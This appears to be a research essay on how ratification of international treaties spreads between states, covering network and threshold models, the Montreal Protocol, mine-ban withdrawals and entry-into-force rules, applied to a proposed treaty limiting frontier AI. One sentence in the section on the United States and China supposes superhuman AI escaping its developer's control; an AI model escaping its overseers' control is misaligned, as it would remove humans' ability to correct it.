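Researchers try to tell the channels apart by changing the weights. They use export competition to represent competition, and a shared religion or language to represent imitation. Tümer and Güçlü did this for 140 countries between 1990 and 2018. They found that learning and competition were the main channels for environmental treaties and that imitation had a weaker effect. But these labels are partly a matter of interpretation. Countries that compete for the same export markets often lie in the same region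 and have similar industries, so a high ρ can't show by itself that a government was thinking about its competitors.

### Neighbours and income groups

Ratifications cluster most clearly by region. *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2010) used the ETH data to compare the influence of other states with that of domestic factors such as income and democracy. A state's odds of ratifying a treaty were about 3% higher for each additional percentage point of states in its region that had already ratified. Because these increases compound, the odds were roughly 4.5 times as high when half the states in the region had ratified as when none had.

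Some of this estimated effect comes from regional treaties in the data, because their members all come from one region, which looks like strong regional influence. Excluding these treaties lowers the coefficient from 0.03 to 0.02. Ratification by half the region then multiplies a state's odds of ratifying by about 2.7 instead of 4.5. These figures are rough because the coefficients are rounded, but the effect is still large.

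The evidence that states follow others at a similar level of income is much weaker. Bellelli and colleagues credit the 2010 study with this finding in their survey, but the effect is about zero in the study's main model. It becomes positive with a more flexible treatment of time and negative when each treaty has its own baseline. The regional effect is the same size in all three versions.

Perrin and Bernauer studied a narrower set of treaties, on cross-border air pollution in Europe, and found that international factors mattered as much as domestic ones. Bernauer and colleagues, using a larger sample in 2010, concluded that international factors mattered more. In 2023, Bellelli and colleagues agreed that states' choices are interrelated but concluded that the characteristics of the agreement matter most. These results are compatible because the 2010 study did not measure what each treaty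 required.

According to the survey, the same 2023 analysis found that a state's probability of ratification rises "by as much as 80 percent if all neighbors ratify the treaty". The survey gives no baseline, so this could mean a relative rise or a rise of 80 percentage points. The relative reading is much more plausible, because an extra 80 percentage points a year would mean that almost every state ratified within a year or two of its neighbours, which the records plainly contradict. On the relative reading, a 2% yearly chance of ratifying would become 3.6%, and the chance of ratifying within ten years would rise from 18% to 31%. This is the upper end of the effect, for a state whose neighbours have all ratified.

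Proximity may matter less when the problem is global. According to the survey, Sauquet (2014) found that neighbours had no significant influence on ratification of the Kyoto Protocol, while trade and investment partners did. Greenhouse gases do the same damage wherever they are emitted, so a government has no special reason to pay attention to its neighbours. The dangers that limits on frontier AI are meant to prevent are global in the same way.

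Human rights treaties also show regional clusters, although they offer governments fewer shared material benefits. Smith's McGill University master's thesis, *It's not what you know, it's who you know* (2019), compares Colombia and Jamaica on the UN convention against torture. Colombia ratified in 1987 while it was fighting guerrillas and drug lords. Jamaica, a stable democracy with a better record on physical abuse by the state, still had not ratified three decades later. Argentina had ratified in late 1986, and by the end of 1991 Bolivia was the only major South American country that had not. Many Caribbean countries had stayed out. Smith then added spatial lags to models of seven UN human rights treaties and concluded that both the amount and duration of social pressure on a state affect ratification.

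### Superpowers before and after 1991

Yamagata, Yang and Galaskiewicz (2016), in *State power and diffusion processes in the ratification of global environmental treaties*, tested whether large states lead small ones, which regional patterns don't show. They studied 166 countries and eight global treaties on subjects from whaling to climate change. They expected each Cold War bloc to follow its superpower, the United States or the Soviet Union. After the Soviet collapse in 1991, they expected powerful states to decide independently and weak states to follow countries like themselves. They ran the same model on the years before and after the collapse.

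The table shows their results as changes in the yearly odds for a state of average power. Every row except the first gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the spatial lag.

| Who had already ratified | 1981–1990 | 1991–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| United States or Soviet Union/Russia | 4.5 to 4.9 times as high | No clear effect (about 1.2 times) |
| Fellow members of international organisations | 1.7 to 1.8 times | No clear effect |
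| Neighbours | No clear effect | About 1.3 times |
| Countries with diplomatic ties | No clear effect | About 1.2 times |
| Countries with the same language | No clear effect | About 1.2 times |

After 1991, weak states still followed the United States or Russia to some extent. For a state one standard deviation below average on an index of national power, ratification by either country raised its odds of ratifying by about 40%. Powerful states barely responded to those two countries or to their own neighbours, and they tended to ratify different treaties than countries with similar incomes did.

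The figure for the Cold War years is large, but it rests on one treaty. The model gives each treaty its own baseline, so its estimate of superpower influence depends only on treaties that first gained a superpower's ratification during the period. By the study's own chronology, at least one superpower had ratified the whaling, wetlands and ocean dumping conventions by 1976, and neither ratified the Law of the Sea or the Basel Convention on hazardous waste before 1991. That leaves the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which both ratified in 1986.

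Many states joined the Vienna Convention after that, but they had other reasons to. Scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and from 1987 any state that wanted to join the Montreal Protocol also had to be a party to the Vienna Convention. The contrast between the two periods is therefore weak evidence that superpower ratification once led other states to ratify and later stopped doing so. The later estimate is better supported, since the United States or Russia ratified four of the treaties for the first time after 1991.

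Yamagata and colleagues also found that seven major powers mostly ratified each treaty within three to five years of one another. After 1990, China and Germany were often among the first to ratify. Japan ratified the climate and biodiversity conventions four months after China, and the Law of the Sea convention thirteen days after.

### Estimating who influences whom

A researcher who uses a spatial lag has to decide in advance whose ratifications matter to whom. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* (Campbell, Marrs and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates this from the ratification records, using a model called a bipartite longitudinal influence network. The network is bipartite because it has two kinds of members, states and treaties, and longitudinal because the data follow them over time. The data cover treaties that were open worldwide between 1972 and 2000, giving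 30,132 state-treaty pairs.

In simplified form, the model predicts whether state i ratifies treaty k in a given year from a score with three parts:

score = Σⱼ aⱼᵢyⱼₖ + Σₘ bₘₖyᵢₘ + characteristics of the state and the treaty

The first sum runs over other states, where yⱼₖ indicates whether state j ratified treaty k in the previous three years and aⱼᵢ is the influence of j on i. The second sum runs over other treaties that state i recently ratified, and bₘₖ is the influence of treaty m on treaty k. One of the largest b values is for the influence of the biodiversity convention on the wetlands convention. States that ratified the first were more likely to ratify the second. Any a or b can be negative, in which case one ratification makes another less likely.

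With 186 states, a has more than 34,000 values, far too many to estimate reliably one by one. They were therefore estimated with the lasso, a method that penalises every value that differs from zero, so a tie stays in the model only if it improves the fit enough to justify the penalty.

The resulting network is sparse, with most states responding to few others and only a few influencing many. Some of the strong positive ties are unsurprising, such as those from the United Kingdom to France, from Iceland to Norway and from the United States to Mexico. Others are puzzling, including one of the strongest, from Cape Verde to Botswana. Campbell and colleagues suggest that Cape Verde, a small island state exposed to climate change, may be an opinion leader, but it is hard to see why landlocked Botswana in particular would follow it. The tie may be a coincidence, since a method that searches tens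 of thousands of pairs is likely to turn up some.

Positive ties were more common between economies of similar size, which differs from the usual picture of strong states leading weak ones. Governments may learn most from countries in a similar position, or these countries may have similar interests that would have led them to the same choices anyway.

### The United States, Russia and the climate convention

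Campbell and colleagues used their fitted model to estimate how much one state's ratification could affect others. They removed only the United States' 1992 ratification of the UN climate convention and compared the predictions for 1993 to 2000 with and without it. Russia's predicted chance of ratifying the convention by 2000 fell from 85% to about 40%, the largest change for any other state.

The model contains no significant direct tie from the United States to Russia. Most of the United States' effect on Russia passes through chains of other states, each influencing the next. The United States has direct ties of some strength to 35 states and reaches another 143 through one intermediary. Its influence was generally larger on the states with direct ties. Russia is an exception, as are Nigeria, Thailand and Uruguay, which also became noticeably more likely to ratify without a significant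 direct tie to the United States.

The chronology in Yamagata and colleagues' study allows a rough check of this estimate. Russia ratified the Basel Convention, the biodiversity convention and the Law of the Sea between 1995 and 1997, although the United States never ratified any of them. If Russia's chance of ratifying each one had been 40%, its chance of ratifying all three would have been only about 6%. These were different treaties, and three cases are very few, but they suggest that the model may exaggerate how much Russia's decisions depended on American ones.

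The experiment also changes one ratification and keeps the rest of history the same. If the United States had refused to ratify in 1992, it would probably have negotiated differently, and the convention might have had a different text. Campbell and colleagues state that their results are correlations consistent with influence, and that their data do not allow a direct test of cause and effect. The jump from 40% to 85% is best read as an illustration of how influence could spread through a network.

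### Can ratification within a region discourage others?

Campbell and colleagues report that states are less likely to ratify a treaty when others in their region have ratified it, which seems to contradict the earlier studies. They suggest that neighbours may compete economically and worry about relative losses. In one of their examples, Kuwait becomes less likely to ratify a treaty after Qatar, another oil exporter, does.

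The finding comes from a second analysis, of where negative ties occur in the network. Negative ties are rare, but the odds of one are about 2.4 times as high between two states on the same continent as between states on different continents. Positive ties also seem somewhat more common within continents, although that difference is not statistically significant. The result may therefore only mean that states pay more attention to their neighbours, whichever way they then react.

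The main model also includes the number of earlier ratifications in the region, which still has a positive coefficient (0.03). This term captures the average tendency to follow neighbours, and the individual ties measure departures from that average. A negative tie from Qatar to Kuwait could therefore mean that Kuwait follows Qatar less than it follows the rest of the region. The study gives good reason to think that some neighbours discourage each other from ratifying, but it does not overturn the finding that states are on average more likely to ratify after others nearby have.

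### From clustering to influence

In 1889, the statistician Francis Galton argued that societies can share a custom because each developed it separately, because they have a common origin, or because one borrowed it from another. A researcher who ignores any of these possibilities can reach a false conclusion. Bernauer and colleagues (2010) applied this warning to treaties. The argument that one ratification leads to another needs four premises:

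1. States with close ties ratify the same treaties, at around the same time, more often than chance would produce.
2. The similarity of these states does not explain the pattern.
3. Events that affected them all do not explain it.
4. They did not make the decision jointly.

If all four are true, the likeliest explanation is that the earlier ratifications changed the later decisions.

Clustering in ratification is well established, at least within regions, but researchers can misjudge it if they only count how many treaties each country ratifies. Davies and Naughton (2014) found that OECD countries ratify similar numbers of treaties, but Bellelli and colleagues point out that two countries can ratify the same number without having one in common. Neighbours can also have similar totals because the same treaties are open to them. Data on each treaty's potential members avoid this problem.

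Similarity between countries is harder to rule out. Every study controls for some characteristics, such as income and democracy. The separate baselines in Bellelli and colleagues' model also account for countries that join most treaties and treaties that attract most countries. But they do not account for Norway and Iceland wanting the same fishing treaties because both depend on fish. In the network model, this shared interest would look like Iceland influencing Norway.

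The fact that Iceland ratified first doesn't show that it led other states to ratify. Researchers use the previous year's ratifications partly so that two states can't appear to cause each other's decisions at the same moment, but this doesn't rule out a shared cause. If two governments decide to join on the same day for the same reason, and one parliament takes a year longer to approve the treaty, the slower state will appear to follow the faster one.

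All these designs have trouble with events that affect several states at once. The models allow the average hazard of ratification to change as a treaty ages, but this does not capture an event that moves one group of states at a particular time. China and Japan ratified the Law of the Sea within two weeks of each other, which is too short for one country's legislature to react to the other's ratification. A better explanation is that a 1994 agreement had changed the seabed mining rules that had kept many industrial countries out. Several South American countries that ratified the torture convention in the late 1980s had recently emerged from military rule, and their new civilian governments had their own reasons to reject torture. Chile is an exception, since it ratified in 1988 while General Pinochet was still in power, so imitation or outside pressure may explain its decision better.

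Joint decisions are most common in the European Union. The EU and its fifteen member states all deposited their ratifications of the Kyoto Protocol on 31 May 2002, as agreed beforehand. The one-year delay in a spatial lag prevents these ratifications from counting as influences on one another. But they can still count as influences on countries that ratified later because they were preparing to join the EU and had to adopt its policies. Yamagata and colleagues' measure of shared membership in international organisations treats the EU as one organisation among many, so it can't separate this obligation from looser influence.

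It is also hard to tell whether ratification itself influences other states. A government that ratifies a treaty early has often campaigned for it as well. Other states may be responding to its diplomats, aid or threats, and might have responded the same way even if its own legislature had refused to ratify. Yamagata and colleagues cite work by Goodliffe and others (2012) in which dependence on other countries for aid or protection led states to join the International Criminal Court. Such ties can matter a great deal even if ratification itself has little effect.

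Some regional influence seems likely, because the pattern holds across hundreds of treaties and after several corrections. The effect is probably smaller than estimated, since most of the rival explanations would inflate the estimates. Estimates for particular pairs of countries are much less reliable.

### Whose ratification would matter for AI?

Bellelli and colleagues advise winning over big states early, which for a frontier AI limit would mean the United States and China. Average effects from environmental treaties are weak evidence of how these two would react to each other. Powerful states were the least responsive in the years after 1991, but the eight treaties studied were mostly undemanding, and one country's ratification changed little for another. Under a cap on training, a Chinese ratification that American inspectors could verify would remove one of the main American objections,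 the fear of falling behind. An American ratification that Chinese inspectors could verify would do the same for China. Each country would be reacting more to a change in its own security than to the other's example.

The evidence is more relevant to Scher and colleagues' prediction that almost every other state would follow the two founders. After 1991, weak states were only moderately more likely to ratify a treaty once the United States or Russia had done so. If a founder's ratification raised a state's chance of joining within ten years by 40%, an 18% chance would become about 25%. The founders' example alone would leave membership far from near-universal, so the draft would have to rely mostly on its sanctions and offers of access to bring states in.

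The Montreal Protocol strengthened such effects by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, which gave a state more reason to join once its suppliers and customers had joined. According to Bellelli and colleagues, Wagner (2016) estimated that this mutual reinforcement made countries ratify 208 days (12%) sooner on average, and that economic dependence was its strongest source. A frontier AI limit with export controls would work similarly. After the two founders, the states whose ratification is most likely to lead others to ratify might then be the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply chips or the machines and materials for making them.

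The Council of Europe's AI convention resembles the treaties in these studies more closely. The EU has already ratified it, and the regional findings suggest that nearby states will be more likely to ratify too. But Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine, which have all signed, are candidates for EU membership and must align their laws with the EU's. If they ratify next, a spatial lag model will show strong regional diffusion, although their membership talks might explain the ratifications equally well. Ratification by Japan or Canada would be better evidence that the EU's decision had influenced others, and would probably influence governments outside Europe more.

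## Tipping points in ratification, and whether they last

One state's ratification can influence another's without starting a chain of ratifications that continues by itself. Even if the EU's ratification led Japan to ratify the AI convention, for example, the convention could still end up with few members. Scher and colleagues' prediction of near-universal membership in a frontier AI limit depends partly on a self-sustaining chain. If one exists, a treaty's supporters need to win over only the first group of states, rather than each state separately.

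A tipping point is the level of membership beyond which more states join because others already have, without new outside pressure. The resulting run of ratifications is called a cascade.

### Diffusion and S-shaped curves

Diffusion can be strong without producing a tipping point. Suppose a fifth of the world's states would belong to a treaty whatever the others did, and every ten percentage points of membership persuade another five percent of states to belong. Membership settles at 40%, since 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. Half the members belong only because others do, but membership ends up at 40% whether it starts at zero or at 90%. A campaign to recruit early members would therefore have no lasting effect.

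When there is a tipping point, the same group of states can settle at low or high membership, depending on how many are members at the start. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* calls the possibility of several resting points the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling's work on the subject.

Treaty membership often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The steep part can look like a cascade even when states ignore one another. Suppose 100 governments independently decide to ratify a treaty on the day it opens, and their legislatures take five years on average to approve it, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 18 months. Nine states will have ratified after three years, 50 after five and 91 after seven, so ratification seems to take off in about the fourth year.

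### A cascade among ten states

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter drew on Schelling's models of segregated neighbourhoods to explain how cascades start and stop. An actor's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that actor, who then acts too. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model works equally well for treaties.

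Suppose there are ten states with thresholds from 0 to 9, one at each level. The state with a threshold of 0 ratifies whatever the others do. Its ratification is enough for the state with a threshold of 1, which is enough for the next, until all ten have joined. Raising the second state's threshold from 1 to 2 increases the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the treaty then stays at one member because no state is willing to be second.

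*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for a full cascade. At every level of membership short of the full group, the number of states with thresholds at or below that level must be greater than the level.

| Members | States with a threshold at or below this number, original group | Same count, second state's threshold raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|
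| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (cascade stops) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

The altered group has only one gap, at one member. If aid or pressure brought in either of the two states with a threshold of 2, the remaining eight would join without further aid or pressure, so this group's tipping point is two members.

A group can also fail to act even when all its members want to. If all ten states had a threshold of 1, meaning each would ratify once one other state had, they would want the treaty far more than the original group does, but none would ratify because none would go first. Low membership is therefore poor evidence of low support. The AI convention had one ratification in October 2026, and the record can't show whether its signatories are waiting for one more state, waiting for ten, or just slow.

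Real governments are less predictable than fixed thresholds suggest. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of acting:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the threshold and L is the current level of participation, both as percentages of the group. A smaller m means more randomness. In the stalled treaty above, membership is 10% and the two waiting states have thresholds of 20%. With m at 0.2, one of the two values Macy and Evtushenko mainly used, each state has about a 12% chance of joining in any round, and if either joins, it could restart the cascade. They found that a little randomness made group outcomes more predictable, because small gaps no longer stopped a cascade permanently. The effect was much stronger in large groups, so randomness should help a treaty open to every state more than a frontier AI limit, which can't start without two particular countries.

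### Do norms tip at one third of states?

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known estimate of the tipping point in 1998, when they wrote that international norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. In their account, a norm spreads before then mainly where campaigners press for it at home. Afterwards, governments adopt it even without domestic pressure, because they want other states and their own citizens to see them as legitimate.

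They offered two examples. By 1930, twenty states, about a third of those that existed, had given women the vote, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. In May 1997, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, and by their count 124 signed the treaty that December. They reported these signatures as ratifications, but nearly all of the states ratified later.

The suffrage example is weak evidence of tipping. The twenty years after 1930 include the Second World War and its aftermath, when defeated, liberated and newly independent countries wrote new constitutions. Many of them had reason to change their voting laws at about the same time, regardless of how many countries had already done so.

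Better data exist for landmines. Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* dates each step in support for the mine ban and the later ban on cluster munitions.

| Stage | Mine ban | Cluster munitions ban |
|---|---|---|
| Before a leading state launched separate talks | 29 states (April 1996) | 30 (November 2006) |
| First conference | 50 (October 1996) | 46 (February 2007) |
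| During the talks | 97 (June 1997) | 65 (May 2007), 82 (February 2008) |
| Signing ceremony | 122 (December 1997) | 94 (December 2008) |
| Following twelve months | 8 more | 10 more |

Support for the mine ban was speeding up well before it reached a third of states. It grew by about one state a month until March 1996, three a month that summer, and more than five a month between October 1996 and June 1997. Support passed one-third during that last period, but Petrova places the tipping point much earlier, at about 30 states (15%), when Canada decided to start talks outside the usual UN forum.

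Cluster munitions fit the one-third claim worse. Support reached 65 states, about a third, in May 2007, and then slowed from roughly six new states a month to two. These rates are rough because the measure of support changes from public statements to attendance, declarations and finally signatures. Still, if one third were a tipping point, support should have grown faster after reaching it.

Neither record shows states joining without new outside pressure, since campaigners and the leading governments kept up their efforts until the signing ceremonies. Some early supporters also seem to have wanted praise for leading. That motive weakens as a treaty gains members, because a state that joins late can hardly claim to be leading.

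Another figure, 25%, comes from a laboratory experiment in which a committed minority of about that size regularly overturned a group's established convention. Pollock notes in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* that activists' use of this figure for whole societies is controversial. Applying it to states is even less safe, because they have much more at stake than the experiment's participants did.

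Finnemore and Sikkink treated one third of states as a rough threshold. They admitted that nobody had a theory of why norms tip, and they stressed that some states matter more than others. France and Britain, which both produced landmines, decided to support the landmine ban in mid-1997, and this may have led other states to join. The ban then spread without the United States. A limit on frontier AI could not do the same, because a third of the world's states could join it even if no country that trains frontier models did.

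Copying the campaign is difficult too. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful ones against landmines and blinding lasers, and judged its strategies suboptimal.

### Strategic complements and substitutes

Whether a treaty can tip depends on how one state's membership changes what another gains by joining. Decisions to join are strategic complements if each state gains more from joining as more states join, and strategic substitutes if it gains less, which gives states one reason to free-ride.

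An international convention on oil tankers shows how complements arise. It requires tankers to carry equipment that reduces the oil they discharge at sea. As more ports comply, a tanker owner benefits more from installing the equipment, and countries have more reason to join. A treaty to clean up a shared lake could produce substitutes instead. Once most countries have cut their pollution, the water may be clean enough that the last country sees little to gain from paying for its own cuts.

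Complements don't always lead to tipping. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, modelled a treaty that requires its members to adopt a clean technology, which is cheaper to run the more countries use it. In simplified notation, the share of countries at the tipping point is:

tipping point = 1 − a / c

Here a is the technology's advantage over existing methods before running costs, and c is the running cost for a country that uses it alone. If a is 6 and c is 10, the tipping point is 40% of countries. If a rises to 8, the tipping point falls to 20%. When a is greater than c, each country would adopt the technology even alone, and other members only lower its running cost. When a is zero or less, no level of membership is enough to make a country adopt it. The decisions are complements in all these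 cases, but there is a tipping point only when a is between zero and c.

### The Montreal Protocol and its trade ban

The Montreal Protocol is the obvious treaty for testing these ideas. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it bans trade in CFCs with countries that haven't ratified. Banerjee (2025), in *World Ozone Day*, counts 198 parties and describes its ratification as universal.

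The trade ban should give each country more reason to join as others join. While the protocol has few members, a non-party can trade CFCs with other non-parties, but each new member shrinks that market until almost nobody is left to trade with. The chemical industry may have added to the effect. Once the market for substitutes was large enough, DuPont and other producers probably stood to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, so they had reason to want every country in the treaty.

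But some countries had reasons to act that did not depend on other members. Sunstein observes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that protecting the ozone layer was worthwhile for the United States and some other nations even if they acted alone. In Granovetter's terms, these countries had a threshold of 0. Poorer countries also gained a new reason to join in 1990, when the parties agreed to set up a fund to help them with the costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

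Statistical studies of the Montreal Protocol disagree about how much states influenced each other's decisions to ratify. In *Why Cooperate?* (2003), Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg used a correlated probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows one state's choice to depend on the choices of others. They rejected free-riding as a reason for not ratifying and found little evidence that states followed their largest trading partners. They concluded that most nations acted without regard for what others did.

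Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, came to a different conclusion. In his model, governments decide in every period whether to join or wait, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. Governments join earlier if their ratifications are strategic complements and later if they are substitutes. Wagner used the actual ratification dates to estimate the speed-up of 208 days, or 12%, mentioned earlier. These figures imply that the effect shortened the average wait from about four years and nine months to about four years and two months.

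The methods can disagree because a yes-or-no outcome contains less information than a date. If influence makes a country ratify after 50 months instead of 57, only a comparison between those months would detect the change, because at three years the country hasn't ratified in either case and by six years it has in both. Wagner's model uses ratification dates, so it can detect much smaller effects.

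Wagner also allowed for more kinds of influence, including reputation, links to other issues and a concern for fairness, while Beron and colleagues looked at the largest trading partners. This difference probably explains less of the disagreement. According to Bellelli and colleagues, trade relationships alone shortened the wait by 11%, so most of the effect came through trade, where Beron and colleagues had found little evidence of influence.

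Wagner's method is more sensitive but depends on stronger assumptions. If alarming news about the ozone layer or the promise of money led several governments to join at about the same time, the estimated effect could reflect that shared cause rather than mutual influence. The decisions were probably complements, and neither study supports the idea that free-riding was a major obstacle.

That does not yet show that ratification of the protocol reached a tipping point. An effect of seven months on a wait of almost five years suggests that most countries would have joined anyway. But the estimate would miss some of the trade ban's influence if governments joined early because they expected to lose trade later.

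Results from other treaties fit the view that trade bans help. Neumayer (2002) studied six treaties and found, according to Bellelli and colleagues, that a country's level of trade mattered for ratifying the three that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol, but not the other three. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 agreements, found that those with provisions restricting economic activity had more amendments and gained more new members. Negotiators may include such provisions mainly when they expect a treaty to grow, so this doesn't prove that the provisions cause growth.

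*Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) found that countries were more likely to ratify five ozone and climate treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, when more countries had already done so. The effect was weaker between countries whose institutions differed greatly in capacity. However, all five treaties reached nearly universal membership, so the sample includes none that stalled. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) models global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020 and lets states leave as well as join. In its simulations, measures that strengthen complementarity lead to full membership sooner.

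### When the outcome depends on expectations

Knowing exactly what every state would gain and lose by joining a treaty might not be enough to predict whether the treaty tips. Suppose the tipping point is 40% and current membership is 35%. A government has reason to join now if it expects others to join, since membership will soon be worthwhile, and reason to stay out if it expects members to leave. Either expectation can come true because governments act on it.

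In Narita and Wagner's model, expectations can decide the outcome when:

d² < 4c / F

The discount rate, d, measures how much less a government values next year's benefits than this year's. F is the cost of switching technology, and c is again the running cost for a country that adopts it alone. Governments with a low d are patient, so they care more about where membership will end up. A low F lets them act on their expectations, and a high c makes their payoff depend more on what other countries do.

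At a discount rate of 5% a year, the starting level of membership determines the outcome with certainty only if F is at least 1,600 times c. Taken literally, this suggests that outcomes near a tipping point are normally unpredictable. But the model treats all countries as identical, and real differences between them might make some outcomes easier to predict. Expectations can also lead all members to leave a treaty, since a member that fears a general exit has reason to leave early.

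### Why five states left the mine ban

A cascade can also run in reverse. If the ten states with thresholds from 0 to 9 have all joined, and an outside threat then makes the state with a threshold of 4 leave for good, the state with a threshold of 9 has only eight fellow members, so it leaves too. The state with a threshold of 8 then has only seven, so it also leaves, and so on. In total, five states leave after the first, and the four with thresholds from 0 to 3 remain.

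The recent withdrawals from the mine ban resemble a cascade of this kind. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes them as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in May 2025, and the government notified the UN in June. Its withdrawal took effect on 27 December, after the required six months' notice, and Estonia and Latvia left on the same day (Brussels Signal, 2025). Finland gave notice on 10 July and left in January 2026. Poland was last, and the Counter-IED Report listed an article marking its official withdrawal on 27 February. Ukraine had also announced that it would leave but had taken no formal steps by January, according to StratPost's *Finland Exits Ottawa Anti-Landmines Treaty*.

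The exits fit a common shock much better than a reverse cascade. A common shock should have affected only exposed states, at about the same time and for the same reason, while a reverse cascade should have spread to members that faced no new danger themselves. All five countries border Russia and cited the increased military danger from it, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs attributed the decision to the country's defence needs in a worsening security environment and did not refer to other states' decisions.

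We can infer little about influence from the order of the exits, because the governments made their decisions before any withdrawal took effect. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving. Finland and Poland had joined the treaty only in 2012, later than most of Europe, and late joiners would also leave first in a reverse cascade. But both announced their plans within a few weeks of the Baltic states, so they were unlikely to be waiting to see how many members would leave.

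Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty when its neighbour Finland left. Neither the Russian threat nor a neighbour's exit was therefore enough to make every exposed member leave.

The five states probably still influenced one another. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* (2026) calls the Baltic withdrawal coordinated. A country that leaves with four allies is also likely to face less criticism than one that leaves alone. Lithuania planned to produce mines with Finland, which would have been harder if Finland had remained bound by the ban. The withdrawals are best described as several governments responding together to a common shock.

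Russia had never joined the treaty, but its invasion of Ukraine made membership look more dangerous to Russia's neighbors, even though other members were still keeping to the ban. A treaty that spread without a major military power can therefore lose members because of what that power does later.

### Would frontier AI limits be complements or substitutes?

Whether a tipping point would last for the United States and China depends largely on what each thinks it could gain by racing alone. Suppose each values a joint halt at 3, both racing at 1, and halting while the other races at 0. That leaves the value of racing while the other halts.

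| Value of racing alone | Gain from halting if the other races | Gain from halting if the other halts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | +1 | Complements, and both may halt |
| 3.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Complements, but neither halts |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | Substitutes, and neither halts |

A government that expects superhuman AI to escape its developer's control should see little value in racing alone, since it would suffer the disaster along with everyone else. A government that sees advanced AI mainly as a source of military and commercial power should value racing alone highly. Its gains from developing AI may even grow when its rival stops, because it would have no serious competitor. Under the same treaty, a rival's ratification could therefore be a complement to one government's own ratification and a substitute for the other's.

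Inspections matter here too. A government that can't tell whether its rival has halted has to plan for the possibility that the rival is still racing, and halting while the rival races is a loss in every row of the table.

The best argument that ratifications are complements for other states is the supply of chips. Under the 2025 draft's export controls, each new member that makes chips or chipmaking equipment would leave outsiders with fewer suppliers, much as each new member of the Montreal Protocol shrank the market for CFCs. Limiting access to existing AI infrastructure to members could have a similar effect.

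There are also good reasons to expect ratifications to be substitutes, with each one reducing other countries' incentive to join. Once most leading developers had stopped, countries still outside the agreement could attract researchers, investors and customers who wanted more advanced systems and had fewer places to go. A small country might also decide that the two founders had already removed most of the danger, and that its own membership would add little safety. The comparison with CFCs is weaker here, because industry found replacements for CFCs that did the same job. Existing AI models could meet many needs, but they would not give a government the advantage it hoped to get from a much more capable system.

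A trade ban can tip a treaty only if outsiders lose more from the ban than they gain by staying out. That seems likely for the many countries that can't make advanced chips and have no realistic prospect of leading in AI, but less likely for a country with its own chip industry and leading developers. So once both founders were in, most states would probably be more willing to join as others did. The founders might not respond to each other's participation in this way. If they did, the agreement would also be easier to break up, since each founder would have most reason to leave when it suspected that the other was about to.

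## Rules that delay a treaty until enough states join

A government may hesitate to join a treaty limiting AI because it fears halting its own projects while a rival continues. A minimum participation rule removes that risk at the moment of joining, because the treaty binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. A government can therefore ratify first without having to halt its projects yet, and if too few others follow, it carries on much as before.

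The rule also changes what a state gains by refusing. A state outside a pollution treaty normally enjoys the cleaner air that results from members' emission cuts. But if its ratification is the last one needed, it has to choose between joining the treaty and having no treaty at all. Once the threshold has been met, the rule gives later states no extra reason to join. Nearly all environmental treaties contain such a rule, according to *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012).

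### Counting, weighting and naming states

The simplest rules count states. The terrorism financing convention needed 22 ratifications, from any states. Other rules also require the states that join to account for a minimum share of whatever the treaty regulates. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting substances in 1986. A few treaties require ratification by specific, named states.

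*Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo, 2014), a student paper at Temple University, argued that negotiators choose demanding rules where free-riding is the main danger. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties in the sample required ratification by particular states or groups of states. That makes sense, because a government can stop torturing prisoners whether or not its neighbours do.

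Three well-known treaties show how much the details matter.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | December 1997 | December 2015 | September 1996 |
| States needed | 55, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 CO₂ emissions | 55, with 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | 44 named states |
| In force | February 2005 | November 2016 | No |
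| Wait after adoption | 7 years 2 months | Under 11 months | 30 years so far |

Kyoto had its 55 states by May 2002, but the emissions condition took much longer to meet. The United States accounted for 36.1% of the industrialised countries' emissions in 1990, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The remaining countries accounted for 63.9%, and the protocol needed 55%, so any country or bloc with more than 8.9% could now block it alone. The European Union (24.2%) ratified in May 2002. Japan, with 8.5%, was just too small to block the protocol and ratified in June. The protocol could then enter into force only if Russia, with 17.4%, ratified it.

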